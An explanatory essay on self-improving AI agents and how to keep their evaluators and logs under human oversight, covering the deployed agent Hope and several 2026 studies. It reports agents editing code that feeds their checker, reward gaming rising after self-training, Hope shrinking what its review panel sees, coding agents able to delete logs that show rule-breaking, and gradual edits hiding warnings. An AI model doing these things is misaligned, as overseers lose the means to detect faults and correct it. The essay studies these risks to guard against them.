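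The tests in this system became harder as the agents improved, which could have made the scores meaningless. To keep them comparable, the researchers had the best agent take the old and new tests and adjusted a difficulty factor c:

new c = old c × (share solved on old test ÷ share solved on new test)

If the agent solves 40% of the old test and 32% of the new one, c rises by a quarter, and every later score is multiplied by c. An error in one comparison carries over into all later ones, so it was important to have a separate set of 244 problems that never changed.

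Other systems protect different parts. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets a model rewrite its harness and its strategy for rewriting the harness, but freezes the code that carries out changes to the strategy. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can edit their own method of self-improvement. They built their own long-term memory and new tools for tracking their performance, while the official evaluation stayed fixed. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), a separate program scores the saved versions only after the run ends, using data the agent never saw.

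An evaluator can change over time. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a system that keeps each evaluator fixed for a period, then replaces it only if a challenger does better on cases with known answers. Like the other systems the paper discusses, this one still depends on something outside the process, such as a formal checker, a set of known answers or human judgement.

The outside judge may also give advice instead of deciding which changes to keep. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that train on tasks they invent for themselves. One small model avoided gaming its reward in 56.1% of test cases before this training and 29.3% afterwards. When a separate model reviewed the training and added its comments to the instructions, the figure afterwards was 53.7%. These percentages match a test of just 41 cases, so they are fairly rough. Self-training also improved one behaviour,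 as the same model complied with fewer harmful requests afterwards, even without a reviewer.

If an agent can control the evaluator's inputs, the protected area has to include every step between the event and the score, as well as the evaluator itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's case study, the checking code was hidden from the agents, but the markers it checked for came from code that the agents could edit. Protecting every step is unusually easy in Lean because the proof itself is the evidence. A greenhouse agent's score depends on the condition of its plants, so the protected area would have to include the camera.

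### A self-modifying agent in daily use

Razzhigaev and colleagues also report on Hope, an agent that has talked with the public since February 2026 by chat, voice, email and other channels. People can suggest improvements, but Hope decides which ones to make. By 6 August it had been running for 161 days and had made 1,085 changes to itself, or almost seven a day.

A panel of language models reviews each change before it takes effect. The harness records a digital fingerprint of the proposed code before and after the review, so Hope can't swap in different code while the panel is reading. The operators control the spending limit and the stop command from outside the agent. Hope never resisted a shutdown in the recorded episodes.

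One of Hope's changes reduced how much code a reviewer could see. Its deep reviews of its own code kept failing. Hope found that they contained more code than the reviewing model could read, although the model had appeared to be unavailable. It replaced the full collection with a smaller selection that gives priority to the files most closely connected to the rest of the program.

A partial review is clearly better than one that fails, and nothing suggests that Hope chose the selection to hide anything. But an agent under review had changed what its reviewer sees. A small script that filters a log may have few connections to other files, so it could easily be left out of the selection. The panel would still see any new edit to that script, but a broader review might miss a fault that was already there.

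The panel blocked 63.5% of Hope's recent attempts to change itself, so the review has a real effect, but the figure doesn't measure how many bad changes it let through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. The owner can also choose a cheaper setting that skips the review of the whole program. Hope is a single case, so we can infer little from its record about how other self-modifying agents would behave.

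Many agents in ordinary use have weaker protection. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, audits of commercial coding tools found that agents can alter or delete the logs on the user's computer, and so erase evidence that they broke a rule. The audits don't show how often agents do this, but the possibility is a good reason to send a copy of the log off that computer.

### Many small edits

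An agent can lose sight of its surroundings, or hide them from its overseer, through small changes that no one would call tampering. Suppose a greenhouse agent edits its log fifty times to keep it short, and each edit removes 2% of the remaining warnings. An overseer who tests each edit with 100 planted warnings will find about two fewer than before, a drop that may seem too small to investigate. After fifty edits, the log will contain only about 36% (0.98^50) of the warnings it would have shown at the start. At Hope's pace, an agent makes fifty changes in just over a week, although few of them would normally affect the log.

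Edits that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the overseer receives a full log and a daily summary of its alarms. The agent stops sending the summary because the log already contains everything in it. Later, it shortens the log by moving repeated alarms to the summary. Either change alone would leave every alarm visible, but together they hide the repeated ones, which probably come from the plants in most trouble.

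*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* reports the same pattern in real systems, where changes pass their tests separately but fail in combination. Lin and colleagues measured a milder form of it. When they added one new part at a time to their original agent, the memory raised its score by 5.6 percentage points, the tools by 3.3 and the control code by 2.2. These gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete new version gained only 7.3. On the hardest tasks, the version with only the new memory did better than the complete one, because several of the new parts made the agent repeat the same checks.

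A rule that every change must improve the agent doesn't prevent drift. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states the rule formally. If A is the current agent, c is a change and J is the expected reward on users' tasks, the agent should adopt the change only if

J(A with c) > J(A)

An agent that always followed this rule would never get worse overall at what the reward measures, but the reward may not measure whether the log still shows faults. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of a new retrieval method that makes answers more accurate but also leads the agent to invent more evidence. The paper recommends stating in advance what each edit is meant to improve, what it must leave unchanged, which test could prove it wrong and how to reverse it.

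Drift is especially hard to correct when the agent uses its own logs to decide what to improve next, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do. Once the logs stop recording a type of fault, the agent has no reason to propose a repair, and an overseer who reads the same logs has no reason to ask for one. Someone has to create a fault on purpose occasionally, for example by letting a test plant dry out, and check that the warning still reaches both the agent and the overseer.
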